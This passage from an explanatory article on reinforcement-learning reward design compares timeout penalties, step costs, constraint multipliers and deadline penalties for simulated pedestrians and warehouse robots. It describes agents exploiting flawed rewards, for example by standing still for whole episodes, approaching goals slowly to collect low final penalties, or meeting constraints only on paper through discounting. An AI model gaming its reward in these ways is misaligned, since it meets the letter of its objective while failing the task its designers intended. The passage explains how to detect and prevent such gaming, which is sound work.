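| 1.33 m/s (most efficient) | 17 |
| 0.5 m/s | 25 |
| 0.1 m/s | 112 |
| 0.01 m/s | 1,115 |
| −0.1 m/s (moving away) | −112 |

The last two rows show why the paper warns about average speed. A pedestrian that has barely moved gets an enormous penalty, which makes training unstable. One that has moved away from its goal has a negative speed, so its penalty becomes a reward of 112. The paper therefore treats any speed below 0.1 metres per second as 0.1, and both pedestrians lose 112.

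A final penalty that assumes the most efficient walking speed avoids these problems but is too low for unfinished walks. A pedestrian can stop at the edge of a crowd and receive a low penalty because the estimate ignores the crowd ahead. In one experiment, pedestrians learned to approach the goal slowly and take advantage of the low final penalty. Discounting probably made this worse. With γ = 0.99, a final penalty of 17 after 200 steps counts for only 2.3 at the start.

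The paper tested the penalties on pedestrians that had learned to walk to their goals and were then trained to save energy. Without a timeout penalty or a reward for approaching the goal, they soon stood still for whole episodes. With the average-speed penalty, they kept some of their ability to reach their goals, but succeeded much less often than pedestrians that also received a reward for each metre of progress.

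Once the pedestrians had that progress reward, the timeout penalty made less difference. In a scenario with a narrow opening, average energy use was 95 with the average-speed penalty and 115 without it. In a corridor, it was 78 with the penalty and 63 without it. The progress reward succeeded partly because it omits the discount factor γ used in true potential-based shaping, so it can change which policy is best. The omission was deliberate, because discounting can make standing still the best policy.

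### Separate limits and deadlines

Instead of choosing the penalties, a designer can set limits on the average duration and the probability of failure, and let training adjust two multipliers. The agent maximises

V − λ × duration − μ × probability of failure

Here λ acts as a step cost and μ as a penalty for failing. After each round of training, the program raises λ if episodes ran longer than the limit and lowers it if they were shorter, but never below 0. It adjusts μ the same way, based on how often the agent fails. If the agent starts to hurry and fails more often, μ rises to counteract the hurrying.

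Limits on duration and failure still allow some idleness. Suppose the warehouse robot may average at most 50 steps and may collide in at most 12% of episodes. The best mix under the 50-step limit alone has the robot wait in 37.5% of episodes, and this mix also meets the collision limit. A limit on failures alone would let the robot wait every time. In *SafeExplorer*, the comparison methods that limit only failures count 1 for each fall and 0 for a timeout, with a limit of 0.05. A robot that stood still would satisfy that limit, and only the task's reward gives it a reason to move.

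Adding a minimum success rate fixes this. If the warehouse robot has to succeed in 85% of episodes, it can wait in at most about 6% of them. But if it also has to keep collisions below 5%, no policy can meet both requirements. Its cautious crossings end in a collision 10% of the time, so to stay within the collision limit it could cross in only half of its episodes. The multipliers would then keep rising, and the designer could infer that the robot can't meet both requirements at its present skill.

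Agents trained with these methods may also exceed their limits in practice. Nangue Tasse and colleagues report that such agents often violated their safety constraints, even with a cost limit of 0, the best setting they found. Discounting can also hide violations. At γ = 0.99, a fall on step 300 counts for just under 0.05, so a robot that fell then in every episode would meet a limit of 0.05 on discounted falls.

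A deadline can replace the step cost. Suppose the agent loses K if the task is unfinished at the deadline, whether it waited or failed. The delivery robot, which succeeds 90% of the time, then prefers an attempt to waiting when 0.9K > 0.1, or when K is above about 0.11. Failing early doesn't avoid the penalty. Without discounting, the agent also gains nothing by finishing early, and a larger K makes the safer route along the far wall more attractive because it fails less often.

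As with selective compensation, this amounts to increasing the prize, here from 1 to 1 + K. But it doesn't help an agent find the goal, since every unsuccessful episode loses the same K. A fully compensated step cost could encourage exploration without changing which policy is best. The agent also needs to see how much time remains, and the deadline has to leave enough time for a cautious route. A ten-step deadline would rule out the twelve-step route along the far wall and force the robot past the stairs.

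Requiring only an attempt is weaker than requiring completion, because if stepping into the warehouse aisle counts as an attempt, the robot can step in and back out, or crash immediately. An attempt requirement is more useful early in training, when the agent can't yet complete the task but needs practice. For a robot that answers requests, the designer can send test requests that the robot can't prevent, and require an answer to each by a deadline.

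When moving closer to an obstacle adds no risk in training, none of these corrections makes the agent keep a safety margin. That requires a direct penalty for closeness, such as Hao's proximity term.

### Testing a reward before training

A designer can find many of these problems before training by scoring a few simple policies under the proposed reward. One script can wait until the time limit, another can fail as soon as possible, and a third can take the quickest route regardless of risk. The designer also needs a careful policy for comparison, which a script or a person controlling the robot can provide. The designer should score all of them with the discount factor, time limit and rules for ending an episode that the agent will face.

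For the warehouse robot with a limit of 100 steps, these are the average returns under five rewards. The step cost is 0.1 wherever there is one, and the deadline penalty K is 1:

| Reward | Wait | Crash at once | Cross hastily | Cross cautiously | Success rate needed to beat waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No charge | **0** | −10 | −1.2 | −0.1 | 91% |
| Plain step cost | −10 | −10.1 | **−1.7** | −2.1 | 18% |
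| Full compensation | **−10** | −20 | −11.2 | −10.1 | 91% |
| Compensation at failures only | −10 | −20 | −3.6 | **−2.9** | 53% |
| Deadline penalty | −1 | −11 | −1.4 | **−0.2** | 83% |

The last column gives the success rate at which a 20-step crossing and waiting have the same average return. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* recommends comparing this kind of break-even point with the risk that the people affected would accept. Compensating only at failures puts the four policies in a sensible order, but the robot would still cross the aisle when nearly half of its crossings end in a collision. Reducing the step cost to 0.01 raises the break-even success rate to 85%.

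The designer should repeat the test from states in the middle of the task, since a robot that has just found a locked door faces a different choice from one at the start. The designer should also score a beginner that never succeeds. For that robot, waiting should have a higher return than crashing. With the plain step cost in the table, it is only 0.1 higher.

If a program learns the reward from demonstrations, the designer can't score the scripts until it has done so. The designer can first use the two small tasks from Freire and colleagues to check whether the learning method is biased towards ending or prolonging episodes, then use the scripts to test the learned reward before training an agent on it.
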